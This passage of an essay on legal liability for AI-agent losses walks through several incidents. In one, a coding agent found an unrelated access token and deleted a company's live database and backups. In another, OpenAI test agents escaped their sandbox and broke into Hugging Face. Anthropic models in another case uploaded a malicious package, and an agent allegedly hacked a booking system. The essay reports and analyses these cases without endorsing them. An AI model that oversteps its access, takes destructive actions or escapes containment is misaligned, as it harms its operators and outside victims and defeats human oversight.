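ForkLog valued the transfer at about $250,000 and SolanaFloor at about $441,000, but the recipient sold everything within about fifteen minutes for roughly $40,000. The sale price is probably the better measure of the loss, since a new token with few buyers rarely sells in bulk at its quoted price. Pash bore the whole loss, though the tokens had been gifts and publicity from the blunder soon pushed the wallet's balance above $300,000. He also had a strong reason to fix the agent because he had built it himself, whereas most consumers will use an agent that somebody else built.

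If a household's AI agent pays $3,000 of rent into the wrong account, the household can normally demand the money back from the recipient, provided it can find the recipient and the money hasn't already been spent in good faith. The household's bank is less likely to help. In the United States, Regulation E, the federal rule on electronic payments from household accounts, limits a customer's loss from unauthorised transfers to $50 if they promptly report a lost or stolen card. But a transfer doesn't count as unauthorised if the customer gave a card or password to the person who made it, unless the customer had already told the bank to stop accepting that person's transfers. Under the official commentary, this is true even if the person exceeds the customer's instructions, such as a nephew who borrows a bank card to withdraw $40 and takes $400.

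A bank will probably argue that the household chose to share its login with the AI agent, though a court could read the rule differently because an agent is not a person. The household would have a better case if the agent had followed hidden instructions that a criminal planted on a web page, because the criminal never had permission to use the account. Regulation E would not have helped Pash, because it covers accounts at financial institutions, not a wallet that its owner controls.

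If the agent buys something, the household also has a contract to deal with. The federal E-SIGN Act and the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which every state except New York has adopted, recognise contracts made by "electronic agents", meaning programs that act without a person reviewing each step. Under the uniform act, a contract can form even if no human knew about it. Under E-SIGN, the agent's action must be legally attributable to the person bound by the contract. A household that set up the agent and gave it a payment card will find that attribution hard to deny.

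The uniform act lets individuals cancel some mistaken orders, but only if they made the mistake themselves while dealing with somebody else's program. A customer who types 400 chairs instead of 40 on a shop's website, and gets no chance to correct the order, can cancel by promptly telling the shop and returning the chairs. If the customer's own agent enters 400, this protection does not clearly apply. The customer would have to rely on the general law of mistake, which can undo a contract if the seller knew or should have known the order was wrong.

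Showing that a seller knew about a mistake may be difficult when the seller also uses software. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), a fault at the currency exchange Quoine led to automated trades at about 250 times the market price, and Quoine reversed them once it noticed. Singapore's Court of Appeal held that Quoine had no right to reverse them. The court looked at what B2C2's programmer knew when writing the trading program, which did not include that Quoine's customers would be trading by mistake. By the same reasoning, a shop whose software automatically accepts a mistaken order for 400 chairs may not have known anything was wrong.

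The household's last option is the developer. Under the consumer terms in force in 2025, OpenAI limited its liability to the greater of $100 and what the customer had paid for the service in the previous twelve months. Anthropic's limit was the same, except that it counted only six months of payments. A household paying $20 a month could therefore recover at most $240 from OpenAI or $120 from Anthropic, which is 8 or 4 per cent of the $3,000. To recover even that, it would have to show that the developer had broken a promise or a duty, and both companies disclaimed any promise that their services would be accurate. Consumer protection laws override such limits in some places, but few people would hire a lawyer over $3,000.

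### A business whose agent deletes its database

PocketOS sells software that car rental companies use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. In April 2026 it was using Cursor, an AI coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. PocketOS's founder, Crane, describes what happened in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent was working on a test version of the system when a login failed. It looked for another way in, found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. The volume contained the live database and its backups. The deletion took nine seconds, and the most recent copy Crane could find was three months old.

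The next day, a Saturday, people arrived to collect cars, but the rental companies had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the companies rebuild reservations from payment histories, calendars and emails. More than thirty hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the data. Leib (2026) reports in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* that Railway restored everything within half an hour of its chief executive contacting Crane on Sunday.

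PocketOS and its customers therefore bore the lasting loss, a weekend of emergency work and disrupted business. Crane did not put a dollar figure on it. He had contacted a lawyer before the data came back, but Leib mentions no compensation from Cursor, Anthropic or Railway.

If the data had been permanently lost, a claim would have started with a dispute over who was to blame. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* notes that responsibility can fall on the model's maker, the cloud provider, the company that customised the agent and the user who gave it the task. All four were involved here. Crane says PocketOS had no warning that a token created for managing web domains could also delete a database. Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, replies for Railway that narrower tokens existed, but concedes that its process did not make the right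 choice obvious. PocketOS had also left the token where an agent could find it.

Crane's strongest evidence against Cursor and Anthropic appears to be a message in which the agent listed the safety rules it had broken. A court should treat the message cautiously, because a language model's explanation of its own behaviour may be plausible but inaccurate. The log of the deletion command would be better evidence.

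Most of the claim would then depend on contracts. PocketOS used Claude through Cursor, so it may have had no contract with Anthropic for this work, and the economic loss rule would be an obstacle to suing Anthropic for negligence. PocketOS's contract claim would be against Cursor. In August 2026 Cursor changed its terms so that customers must sue in one of two Texas counties instead of going to arbitration, according to ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026). Customers still cannot join a class action, and they have one year to bring federal claims and two years to bring state claims.

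Businesses that deal directly with a model developer also face a cap on what they can recover. Anthropic's commercial terms in 2025 limited most claims to the fees the customer had paid in the previous twelve months and excluded lost profits. Under such a cap, a company that pays $2,400 a year for an agent that permanently destroys $100,000 worth of records could recover at most 2.4 per cent of its loss. A bank that spends millions on the same service has a higher cap and may be able to negotiate a better one.

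Developers also offer business customers indemnities, which are promises to cover claims that other people bring against those customers. Anthropic and OpenAI promised in their 2025 business terms to defend customers accused of infringing copyright or other intellectual property through ordinary use of the service. They did not promise to cover a customer's own lost data or a third party's lost money. Some indemnities instead require a customer who misuses the service to cover claims against the developer.

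The car rental companies could seek compensation from PocketOS under their own contracts, but a small software company might not have been able to pay them all. They had no contract with Cursor, Anthropic or Railway, and they had lost bookings and working time but suffered no injury or physical damage.

Railway made the most concrete change. Its website already gave users 48 hours to undo a deletion, but the older interface that the agent used deleted data at once. Within days, Railway extended the 48-hour delay to that interface. Under a rule that made only Anthropic liable for the loss, Railway would not have been liable, even though it could prevent a repeat most cheaply. Better training might also have stopped the agent from searching for a token.

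### A stranger whose systems an agent breaks into

In July 2026 agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* describes an attack by hundreds of agents that lasted about two and a half days. OpenAI says it learned of the attack only days later, when Hugging Face told it.

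Hugging Face counted 17,600 actions by the agents, most of which failed, according to Fortune (2026). A Hugging Face employee said that every destructive cloud command had run in a mode that only simulates the result. But the agents obtained confidential information, including passwords and keys for live systems. Hugging Face's loss was therefore mainly the exposure of this information and the cost of investigating the attack and securing its systems again. It has not published a total.

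Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI for a full record of the agents' actions and $100 million worth of computing power. The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it* explains that the computing power would help Hugging Face's community build cyber defences, so the figure does not measure the company's own loss. OpenAI had not agreed by 27 July. TechSpot reported that Delangue was not suing.

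Anthropic's models also broke into outside systems during security tests. The company's own account, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), covers four cases. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. In one case, a model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. In *When a rogue AI agent hacks a company, who is liable?*, Stan (2026) answers that nobody is quite sure.

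American hacking law may help these victims because it covers purely financial loss. Under the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a victim of unauthorised access can sue if it loses at least $5,000 in a year. That total can include the cost of investigating the break-in and restoring data, as well as revenue lost while its service was down. The economic loss rule does not block such a statutory claim.

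A victim would have difficulty proving intent. The relevant parts of the act require someone to access a computer intentionally, or to transmit harmful code knowingly and cause damage intentionally. OpenAI and Anthropic meant their agents to attack test targets, and did not choose the companies the agents actually reached. A victim could argue that the agent's own choice of target counts as intent, but an agent is not a legal person, and courts have not settled whether its "intent" belongs to the company running it. The act also rules out civil claims for the negligent design of software, so a victim can't instead argue that the developer was careless.

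An older claim, trespass to chattels, protects people against deliberate interference with their belongings, including computers. In *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003), a former Intel employee had sent thousands of critical emails to staff. The California Supreme Court rejected Intel's claim because the emails had neither damaged its computers nor interfered with how they worked. The time staff spent reading and blocking the emails did not count as harm to the computers. Hugging Face has a stronger claim than Intel had, because the agents gained control of parts of its systems, but a stranger whose files an agent only reads might lose for the same reason Intel did.

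Intent is even harder to prove when a customer is running the agent. Axios describes an Australian who asked an agent only for a place in a sold-out fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed somebody else, and the developer may have known nothing about it. The person who was removed lost too little to sue over, and so did the gym, unless its system is expensive to repair.

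Victims can still sue for negligence. Axios quotes two law professors on this who disagree mainly in emphasis. Ryan Calo doubts that courts will hold developers strictly liable for AI that the courts consider socially useful, so victims would need to prove careless testing, monitoring or safeguards. Anat Lior thinks courts can sometimes infer fault from what happened, such as a self-driving car running a red light, without examining the inside of the model. Carelessness seems about as easy to infer from an unauthorised break-in, but a driver clearly owes other road users a duty of care, and a developer may not owe one to a stranger who has lost only money.

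### The lawsuits against OpenAI

Hugging Face did not sue OpenAI, but a nonprofit called Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) did. It filed its complaint in San Francisco Superior Court on 29 September 2026 (Lotz, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, 2026; ABC News, *AI safety group sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, 2026). LASST alleges that OpenAI violated California's computer crime statute by knowingly accessing Hugging Face's systems without permission, taking data and introducing harmful code (Bot Mutiny, *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach*, 2026).

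The statute lets the owner of a computer sue for damages, but LASST doesn't own Hugging Face's computers. It therefore relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law, which requires it to show that it lost money or property itself. It alleges that it lost dozens of hours of staff time briefing regulators and the public about the break-in instead of working on other projects. This claim has some legal support, because the California Supreme Court accepted diverted staff time as a loss under this law in 2023, in a doctors' association's suit against the insurer Aetna.

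LASST alleges that OpenAI knew about its agents' behaviour before the attack on Hugging Face (Law360, *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*), and its best evidence is the sequence of events. According to the complaint, agents had reached the internet by 26 May through Artifactory, a software tool in the test environment, and seized control of the tool on 26 June. OpenAI took Artifactory offline on 5 July and resumed testing two days later, and the break-in at Hugging Face began on 10 July. If OpenAI knew by 5 July that its agents were getting out, its decision to resume testing looks worse than ordinary carelessness. A court would still have to decide whether knowing that agents might break into some company is the same as knowingly breaking into Hugging Face.

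LASST also invokes section 1714.46 of California's Civil Code, in force since January 2026, which bars developers and users of AI from arguing in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. This should stop OpenAI from blaming its agents, but LASST must still prove the rest of its case, and OpenAI can still argue that it did not act knowingly.

OpenAI called the break-in serious but the lawsuit "completely without merit". In October the case was still at its earliest stage, and the court had not ruled on these arguments. Even if LASST wins, Hugging Face will receive nothing, because LASST has asked for court orders and legal fees, not damages.

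California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed a separate suit against OpenAI on 16 November (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). The state alleges unfair competition and public nuisance, and says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It argues that people who use the internet should not have to pay to protect themselves from AI companies' unsafe experiments. This is close to the economic case for liability, but the state is seeking penalties and changes to OpenAI's conduct, not compensation for each victim.

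California is seeking $2,500 for each proven violation, according to EconoTimes' *California Seeks Injunction Over Alleged OpenAI Agent Breaches* (2026), so the total will depend on how a court counts violations. The penalty would be $200,000 if the court counted 80 losses of control, $1.75 million if it counted each of the about 700 agents involved in the July attack, and $44 million if it counted each of those agents' 17,600 actions. For a company of OpenAI's size, an order restricting how it tests its models could matter far more than any of these sums.

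The federal government is also relying on existing law. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House AI adviser David Sacks prefer existing liability laws to new rules. Legal experts told Eastland that those laws might be too weak and that few precedents establish how careful a developer must be.

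### The same losses in England

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of judges and lawyers that explains how English law applies to new technology, issued a draft legal statement on AI harms for consultation in January 2026. It concluded that existing law can deal with most cases. An AI system has no legal personality, so it cannot be liable for anything, and the company using it is not automatically responsible in the way an employer is for an employee. The victim needs a contract claim or must show that a person or company was at fault.

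A stranger with a purely financial loss would still need an exception to the usual bar on such claims in negligence, such as the developer having assumed responsibility toward them. Britain's Computer Misuse Act makes unauthorised access a crime, but it also requires knowledge and, unlike the American act, does not let victims sue for damages. Hugging Face would probably have had a weaker claim in London than in California.

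Customers are somewhat better off. A British consumer can claim if digital content they bought damages their device or other files because the supplier failed to take reasonable care, and any contract term limiting that claim must be fair. If courts treat an AI agent as digital content, a household could claim for photographs the agent deleted, but not for rent it sent to the wrong account. English courts can also reject an unreasonable cap on liability in a company's standard terms when English law governs the contract. A business in PocketOS's position could then ask a judge whether a cap that let it recover only 2.4 per cent of its loss was reasonable.

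### What Anthropic told its investors

Before Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, it warned in its prospectus that customers and users could bring claims over what autonomous agents do, and that the legal framework was uncertain (Reuters, *Anthropic Says Rogue AI Agents Pose Uncertain Legal Risk For Company*, 2026). According to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Flags 'Significant & Unpredictable' Legal Risk From Autonomous AI Agents*, the company called the risk "significant and unpredictable" and was unsure how well its contracts would protect it.

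Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, counts 93 pages of risk factors in Anthropic's 335-page filing, compared with 38 in SpaceX's. One of these risks is that agents might "take harmful actions independently and at scale". Because investors can sue over a risk that a company left out, companies have reason to list every one they can think of, so the warning does not show that Anthropic expects to pay much. But it is evidence that Anthropic does not regard its liability caps as complete protection, and that its managers and lawyers have thought about claims that may involve no physical harm.

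### Insurance for agents' mistakes

Insurers separate physical from other losses in much the same way as the courts. Most American businesses carry general liability insurance, which pays when they injure someone or damage property. The standard policy has stated since 2001 that electronic data is not tangible property, so it would not have covered a claim over PocketOS's database. It would not cover a stranger's missing money either.

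In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for harm from generative AI. Because the standard policies already left out most lost data and money, the exclusions mainly remove cover for physical harm, along with some claims for defamation and similar wrongs. They could leave a developer or deployer more exposed to injury claims, which would widen the difference between physical and purely financial failures. Some insurers have also written AI exclusions for professional liability policies, which do normally cover clients' financial losses.

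Victims may have their own insurance. Cyber policies can cover lost data and interrupted business, as United's did after the CrowdStrike outage, but some pay only after an attack or a system failure. If a company's own agent used a valid token to delete a database, an insurer might dispute whether either had happened. Crime policies have a similar gap because they cover payments induced by fraud, but not payments an agent miscalculated.

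A few insurers now sell policies for these mistakes. Armilla, working with underwriters at Lloyd's of London, covers claims arising when an AI system performs worse than expected. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company tests agents against a safety standard before insuring the businesses that sell them. Such policies could give sellers a reason to prevent financial losses that tort law does not compensate, since an agent that fails the tests would cost more to insure. But a liability policy pays only when the insured company owes somebody money, so a seller has little reason to buy cover for a stranger's loss if the stranger has no legal claim.

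### How much of the loss reaches the developer

The internalised share differs greatly between the three victims. The figures below are rough judgements based on the contract caps and the chance that a victim sues and wins. They leave out lost sales.

| Victim | Who bears most of the loss now | Developer's likely share |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer whose agent misdirects $3,000 | Consumer, unless the recipient returns it | 0 to 8 per cent |
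| Small business whose agent destroys $100,000 of records | The business and its customers | 0 to 3 per cent |
| Stranger, after a break-in by a customer's agent | The stranger | 0 to 5 per cent |
| Stranger, after a break-in by the developer's own test agents | The stranger, so far | 10 to 50 per cent |

The last estimate is the least certain. No contract caps the developer's liability to a company like Hugging Face, and the developer cannot point to a customer who gave the agent its task. A victim that sues could recover nearly all its losses if a court accepts that the developer acted knowingly. If the victim never sues, the developer pays only its own lawyers and any penalties. The developer may also act before any court orders it to. By late August OpenAI had said it was watching its agents' reasoning and actions more closely during training, according to Fortune (2026).

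In the worked example with separate budgets, a developer spends about 0.7 on preventing financial losses if it bears 3 per cent of them, about 1.8 if it bears 8 per cent, and 9 if it bears them all. Lost sales would raise the amounts spent by developers that bear only part of the loss, perhaps considerably for a company that sells mainly to businesses. Crane's post drew more than 6.8 million views, which is bad publicity for any coding tool, but he told ABC News a few days later that he was "still extremely bullish on AI" and would keep using it every day.

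These estimates partly contradict the theory's prediction that developers would neglect strangers' financial losses most. Hacking statutes can give a stranger a stronger claim than a paying customer has if somebody broke into the stranger's computer and a court can find the necessary intent. The trading firm in the office block has no such claim because the agent closed the firm's connection without entering its systems, and the developer's share of that $50,000 is still close to zero.

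## Does liability change what companies prevent?

The share of a loss that a developer bears matters only if developers respond to it. No published study appears to compare what AI developers spend on safety under different liability rules. Developers rarely disclose that spending, and many sell the same system in every country, which leaves researchers little to compare. The available evidence comes from other industries, where a law, a wave of lawsuits or a private rule changed who paid for a loss.

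### Aircraft makers and pilots

In 1994 the US Congress exempted makers of small aircraft from most product liability claims once an aircraft was 18 years old. Helland and Tabarrok (2012), in *Product Liability and Moral Hazard*, used this age limit to estimate how liability affects accidents, since planes of the same model could fall on either side of it. Accidents became about 13.6 per cent less likely when the manufacturer's liability ended, according to Tabarrok's own account of the results in *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (Marginal Revolution, 2013).

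Owners and pilots who could no longer expect compensation from the manufacturer seem to have become more careful. Mother Jones (2013) reports that they retired older aircraft, flew less at night, and took more precautions, such as wearing seat belts and filing flight plans. Modest changes in how much and when they flew explain most of the improvement.

This evidence against liability is weaker than it looks because the manufacturers had built these planes decades earlier and no longer controlled them, so they could do little to make them safer. The study therefore measures how users respond to manufacturers' liability, not how manufacturers do. An AI developer, however, can update or withdraw an agent long after selling it. Ending the developer's liability might lead users to set lower spending limits, but it would also give the developer less reason to fix faults that only it can fix. A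 stranger whose account the agent empties has no similar way to take precautions. Congress made an exception for bystanders, so anyone hurt on the ground by an old plane can still sue its maker.

Liability can also make a product so expensive that people use something more dangerous. Nelson and Drews (2008), in *Strict Product Liability and Safety*, studied the years before the exemption, when the industry's liability expenses rose by 775 per cent between 1976 and 1986. They calculate that this increase reduced sales of new small aircraft by 90 per cent. Pilots kept flying old planes, and the ageing fleet raised the accident rate by 25 to 35 per cent between 1981 and 2000. Some buyers turned to homebuilt planes, which have more accidents.

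The first step in that argument is the weakest, because a recession and high interest rates also hurt aircraft sales in the early 1980s. The mechanism could still apply to AI. If liability for lost money doubled the price of a well-tested bookkeeping agent, some businesses would probably build their own from free models, leaving them no company to sue.

### Implants and scanners

Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo have studied liability and invention in medicine, where the harm is also mostly physical. Their 2022 paper, *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?*, examines American companies that supplied polymers to the makers of medical implants. Around 1990 a manufacturer of jaw implants went bankrupt, and injured patients sued DuPont, which had supplied the Teflon in the implants. Other suppliers realised they could face similar claims over a material that earned them very little.

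The researchers compared how innovation changed in implants and in similar technologies that the lawsuits did not affect, a method called difference-in-differences. Innovation in implants fell sharply, but the lawsuits had no significant effect on patents for the polymers. Several large suppliers had restricted sales to implant makers, which was cheaper than developing a safer material. A company that licenses a language model to thousands of businesses is in a similar position. If payment agents bring in 1 per cent of its revenue and most of its lawsuits, it may forbid customers to use the model for payments. That prevents mistaken payments, but customers also lose a service they may have valued. The study mostly measures invention, however, and a fall in the number of new implants is weak evidence of whether the remaining ones became safer.

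*Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (2026) is more relevant to safety. It combines data on lawsuits against leading medical device companies with records of their new products. Galasso and Luo found that companies, even those that were not sued, introduced fewer new products in the categories that attracted lawsuits. They did not introduce fewer in their other categories, and their patenting did not slow. The lawsuits also appear to have led companies to develop safer devices.

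The worked example fits the lack of spillover better with separate budgets than with a fixed total. If the companies had a limited number of engineers to share across categories, trouble in one category should have changed what they did in the others. But this is only weak evidence, because the study counted product launches, not hours of safety work.

The most relevant study of which failures companies prevent is Galasso and Luo's *Risk-Mitigating Technologies*. In late 2009 the American press reported that hospitals had given patients far too much radiation during CT scans. Galasso and Luo compared patents and regulatory clearances for radiation diagnostic devices with those for other devices, before and after the reports. They found that public alarm led companies to develop more technology for reducing radiation risk and bring more new products to market.

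Liability law did not change in 2009, however. Hospitals and patients became more worried about radiation, which gave manufacturers a commercial reason to respond, and some may also have feared lawsuits. The Food and Drug Administration reacted too. Its average approval time for radiation devices rose substantially compared with other devices, according to the online appendices (2020). An increase in work on radiation also doesn't prove that manufacturers did less about other dangers. The result suggests that a well-publicised failure can redirect safety work without any new liability, at least when buyers care about it. Hospitals bought the scanners and answered to the patients, but nobody who buys an AI agent has a comparable reason to worry about the trading firm in the office block.

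### Cash machines in Britain and America

Payment fraud provides a better test because its victims lose only money. Regulators and card companies have several times changed who bears that loss while the machines, cards and bank transfers stayed much the same. If losses then change, liability is a more likely explanation than it would be if engineers had also redesigned the product. An important difference from an AI agent misreading an invoice is that criminals look for ways around new safeguards.

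The earliest comparison comes from *Why Cryptosystems Fail*, in which Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson surveyed how retail banking systems went wrong. He found that most frauds resulted from implementation errors and management failures, not from criminals breaking codes, so banks could have prevented many of them with ordinary care.

American banks had a stronger reason to take that care. Federal rules required them to refund a disputed cash withdrawal unless they could prove that the customer was responsible. Many then installed cameras at their cash machines. British banks could insist that their systems made no mistakes and that customers who complained of "phantom withdrawals" were lying, confused or the victims of dishonest relatives. *ATM Fraud and British Banks* (Schneier, 2005) describes how banks used the courts in the early 1990s to avoid fixing a fragile system.

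In a 2001 essay, *Why Information Security Is Hard*, Anderson wrote that British banks grew careless and later suffered epidemics of fraud. He wrote that American banks spent less on security but had less fraud, because they spent the money more effectively. If he is right, a company's safety budget is a poor guide to what it prevents. Some of that budget may go toward avoiding liability instead. In *Liability and Computer Security*, Anderson writes that many security systems are at least as much about shifting liability to somebody else as about reducing risk. An AI developer could similarly shift liability to users by making them approve every payment. Users who see fifty requests a day will soon approve them without reading them, but the developer can still blame them for any mistake.

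Anderson relied on cases and interviews, and he had advised customers in some of the British disputes. The two countries also differed in ways other than their refund rules. The comparison makes it plausible that liability affects how much care companies take, but it cannot measure the effect.

### The American switch to chip cards

On 1 October 2015, American card networks changed who paid for counterfeit cards used in shops. The bank that issued the card had usually borne the loss, but now the merchant did if the card had a chip and the merchant had no terminal that could read it. Fortune (2015) cites an estimated cost of $8.65 billion for the whole changeover and attributes merchants' willingness to pay for terminals to the shift in liability. Joyce reports in *EMV shift is on* that some small merchants decided a terminal would cost more than the fraud it prevented. A café that expects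 $50 a year in counterfeit payments has little reason to buy a $500 terminal, so the small merchants' refusal fits the theory, as do the large merchants' purchases.

Fumiko Hayashi, an economist at the Kansas City Fed, found that chip-to-chip payments rose from less than 5 per cent of in-person debit and credit card transactions in 2015 to nearly 90 per cent in 2022. Fraud did not fall to match. These are the losses on debit cards, in cents for every $100 spent in person:

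| Type of fraud | Network | 2015 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfeit card | Visa, Mastercard and Discover | 9.0 | 9.1 |
| Counterfeit card | Networks that traditionally use a PIN | 3.2 | 1.7 |
| Lost or stolen card | Visa, Mastercard and Discover | 1.6 | 4.5 |
| Lost or stolen card | Networks that traditionally use a PIN | 1.1 | 1.6 |

Counterfeiting on the large networks dropped to 6.6 cents per $100 by 2017 and then climbed back. American cards still had a magnetic stripe, which criminals could copy with a device hidden in a fuel pump or cash machine. They could use the copy in shops without a chip reader, or damage the chip so that the terminal read the stripe instead. The large networks also did not require a PIN, so anyone could use a stolen card. In France and Australia, counterfeit fraud was about 0.1 cents per $100 in 2021.

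The rule tied a merchant's liability to its equipment. Once a shop had the terminal, it had little further reason to prevent counterfeit fraud, even though the terminal alone was not enough to stop it. Similarly, a law that excused any AI developer whose agent displayed a confirmation screen would probably lead many developers to add one, whether or not it reduced users' financial losses.

Criminals can also respond to better security in shops by moving online, where the chip isn't used. Online fraud surged in many countries after they adopted chips. Hayashi (2025), in *Card-Not-Present Fraud Rates in the United States*, found no such surge in America. On the large networks, online debit fraud rose by more than 2 cents per $100 in the two years before the shift and by less than 2 cents in the two years after it. Hayashi suggests this was partly because American companies had already adopted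 fairly advanced tools against online fraud, and partly because fraud in shops was still easy enough that criminals had less need to move online.

The chip case is a rather poor example of liability changing without a change in technology, because the new rule and the new cards arrived together. It shows that liability can make companies buy a particular safeguard, but not whether they would have reduced fraud more under a rule that charged them for every loss.

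### Publicity without liability

Laws that require companies to tell people when their data has been breached create a different kind of pressure. They don't by themselves make a company pay for the resulting harm, but the company may take more care because it fears losing customers. Every American state now has such a law, and the states adopted them in different years, which helps researchers test whether this pressure works.

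*Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) used this staggered adoption to compare identity theft reported to the Federal Trade Commission from states with and without a law between 2002 and 2009. It found that the laws reduced identity theft caused by data breaches by an average of 6.1 per cent. An earlier draft, which covered the years to 2007, put the reduction at 2 per cent (Schneier, *State Data Breach Notification Laws*).

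Even the larger figure does not show that companies improved their security. People who learn of a breach can cancel their cards and watch their accounts, which would reduce identity theft even if the company changed nothing. The method could also underestimate the benefit, because a retailer with shops in forty states would probably improve security for all its customers once a few states had passed laws. Customers in the remaining states would then benefit too, which would shrink the difference between states.

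*Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?* (2024) concludes that the effectiveness of data breach notification laws is "far from settled". In *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?*, Kesari argues that researchers should stop treating them as one kind of law, because some also require reports to regulators or let victims sue. The distinction matters for AI because, if a law only required developers to report their agents' financial mistakes, the share of the losses that developers bore would depend on whether customers cared.

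### Britain's refunds for scam victims

Britain's move from voluntary to mandatory refunds for authorised push payment fraud is the most informative test so far. In this type of fraud, a criminal tricks someone into making a bank transfer, for example by posing as a builder who is owed money. In 2023, members of a voluntary refund code, including many large banks, refunded 68 per cent of their customers' losses, while other firms refunded 17 per cent. Since 7 October 2024, the victim's payment firm has had to refund eligible losses of up to £85,000, normally within five business days. The firm that received the money must pay half of the refund.

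The receiving firm's position is especially relevant to AI. The firm provided the account that the criminal used, but the victim is normally another firm's customer and has no contract with it. The victim's loss is also purely financial. Before the rule, receiving firms generally paid nothing towards such losses, even if they had signed the code.

The Payment Systems Regulator, which made the rule, commissioned Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026). The consultants collected data from 23 payment firms for April 2023 to September 2025 and held 25 interviews with firms, consumer groups and others. They found that people lost about 21 per cent less to these scams in the rule's first year than in 2023, a reduction of £73 million a year. Losses fell from £181 to £116 for every £1 million sent.

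The rate of scam money received fell most at the firms that stood to lose the most. It fell by between 52 and 94 per cent at the five firms where it had been highest, and by at most 23 per cent at the five where it was lowest, some of which saw no fall at all. Firms strengthened their checks on customers who might be receiving stolen money and began delaying suspicious payments. One firm outside the old code called the new rule "the main driver behind the investment" in its controls, and its losses were about half what it had forecast.

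The evaluation had no control group, because the rule applied to every firm at once. Firms with unusually bad figures in 2023 would probably have improved somewhat anyway, and those with the weakest controls had the easiest improvements left to make. Banks were also extending a service that checks whether the account name matches the one the payer typed, although it had covered about 90 per cent of transactions since 2020. The firms also knew their regulator would read what they said. Still, receiving firms faced the largest new liability, and even those that had long refunded their own customers reported new work on incoming fraud.

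UK Finance (2026), the banks' trade association, disputes the fall reported by Frontier Economics. It points out that losses to this kind of fraud rose by 19 per cent in 2025, to £576.4 million according to Seers (2026). But UK Finance counts a scam when the bank closes the claim, and includes business and international payments. Frontier Economics counts it on the day of the payment, and leaves out scams that victims took more than six months to report, so that later months are comparable with earlier ones. Victims of investment scams may take 18 months on average to come forward, so many of the claims closed in 2025 concerned payments made before the rule. The fall is therefore fairly well supported for scams that victims notice quickly, but it is unknown whether losses to investment scams fell.

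Firms refunded £316 million, or 88 per cent of the money lost in eligible scams, between October 2024 and March 2026, according to the latest figures from the Payment Systems Regulator (2026). These figures do not show whether firms prevented more scams, and they exclude claims outside the rule. Across all confirmed scams of this type in the evaluation, refunds rose from 54 to 65 per cent of losses.

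### Where the fraud and the effort went

Some of the fraud moved to transfers abroad, which the refund rule doesn't cover. Losses on these transfers had been stable for several years, then rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025. If the rule caused all of that £39 million increase, the increase offset more than half of the £73 million saved. Losses to scams involving cryptocurrency exchanges also grew, from about £59 million to £153 million, but they were already growing before the rule.

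The rule's estimated net benefit depends heavily on how much fraud it displaced. After subtracting the extra £44 million to £56 million a year that payment firms spent on fraud prevention and administration, the evaluation found a net benefit of £17 million to £29 million. When Frontier Economics added an estimate for scams not yet reported and attributed all the growth in international scams to the rule, the result fell to between a loss of £4 million and a gain of £8 million. The consultants think the true figure is higher because fraud would probably have grown without the rule.

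For AI agents, this kind of displacement is a concern mainly when a criminal manipulates the agent with hidden instructions, rather than when the agent makes its own mistakes, because criminals seek out the least protected accounts. If a developer secures bank transfers, for example, criminals may direct its agent to buy gift cards instead.

The evaluation also has some direct evidence on whether different kinds of safety work compete. Some firms said the new rule had diverted resources from preventing other frauds, while others said their investment had improved fraud prevention in general. One bank said that without the rule, it would not have made major changes to its checks on receiving accounts during another large programme, because it had limited "bandwidth". Diversion and shared precautions therefore both seem to occur, even within one industry under one rule. But all of this work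 concerned financial crime, so the evidence can't show whether a developer would take testers away from preventing injuries.

Fears that firms would withdraw services have not come true so far. The consultants found no sign of more firms leaving the market or fewer entering it, although customers faced more checks on risky payments and some people in the industry expected firms to drop riskier customers. The regulator had cut the maximum refund from a planned £415,000 after banks objected, according to Which?'s *How scam refund rules are reducing fraud*. The lower cap still covers more than 99 per cent of eligible claims, but it protects small firms from the largest claims. A year is a short time to judge by, and the regulator planned a formal consultation on the policy for December 2026.

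Customers do not appear to have become careless either, though the aircraft study might suggest they would. Firms rejected only about 3 per cent of claims because the customer had not taken enough care. Perhaps most customers did not expect a refund and so had no reason to take less care, since only 24 per cent of consumers in a January 2025 survey knew the rule existed.

Britain also tried publicity. From October 2023, the regulator published how much fraud the largest banking groups suffered and how much they refunded. Firms used the figures to compare themselves with competitors, but few described them as a main reason for investing in fraud prevention, and Frontier Economics found no clear evidence that customers left the worst performers. Liability seems to have had more influence than reputation here, though most of the large groups in the rankings had already been refunding many victims.

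### From banks to AI developers

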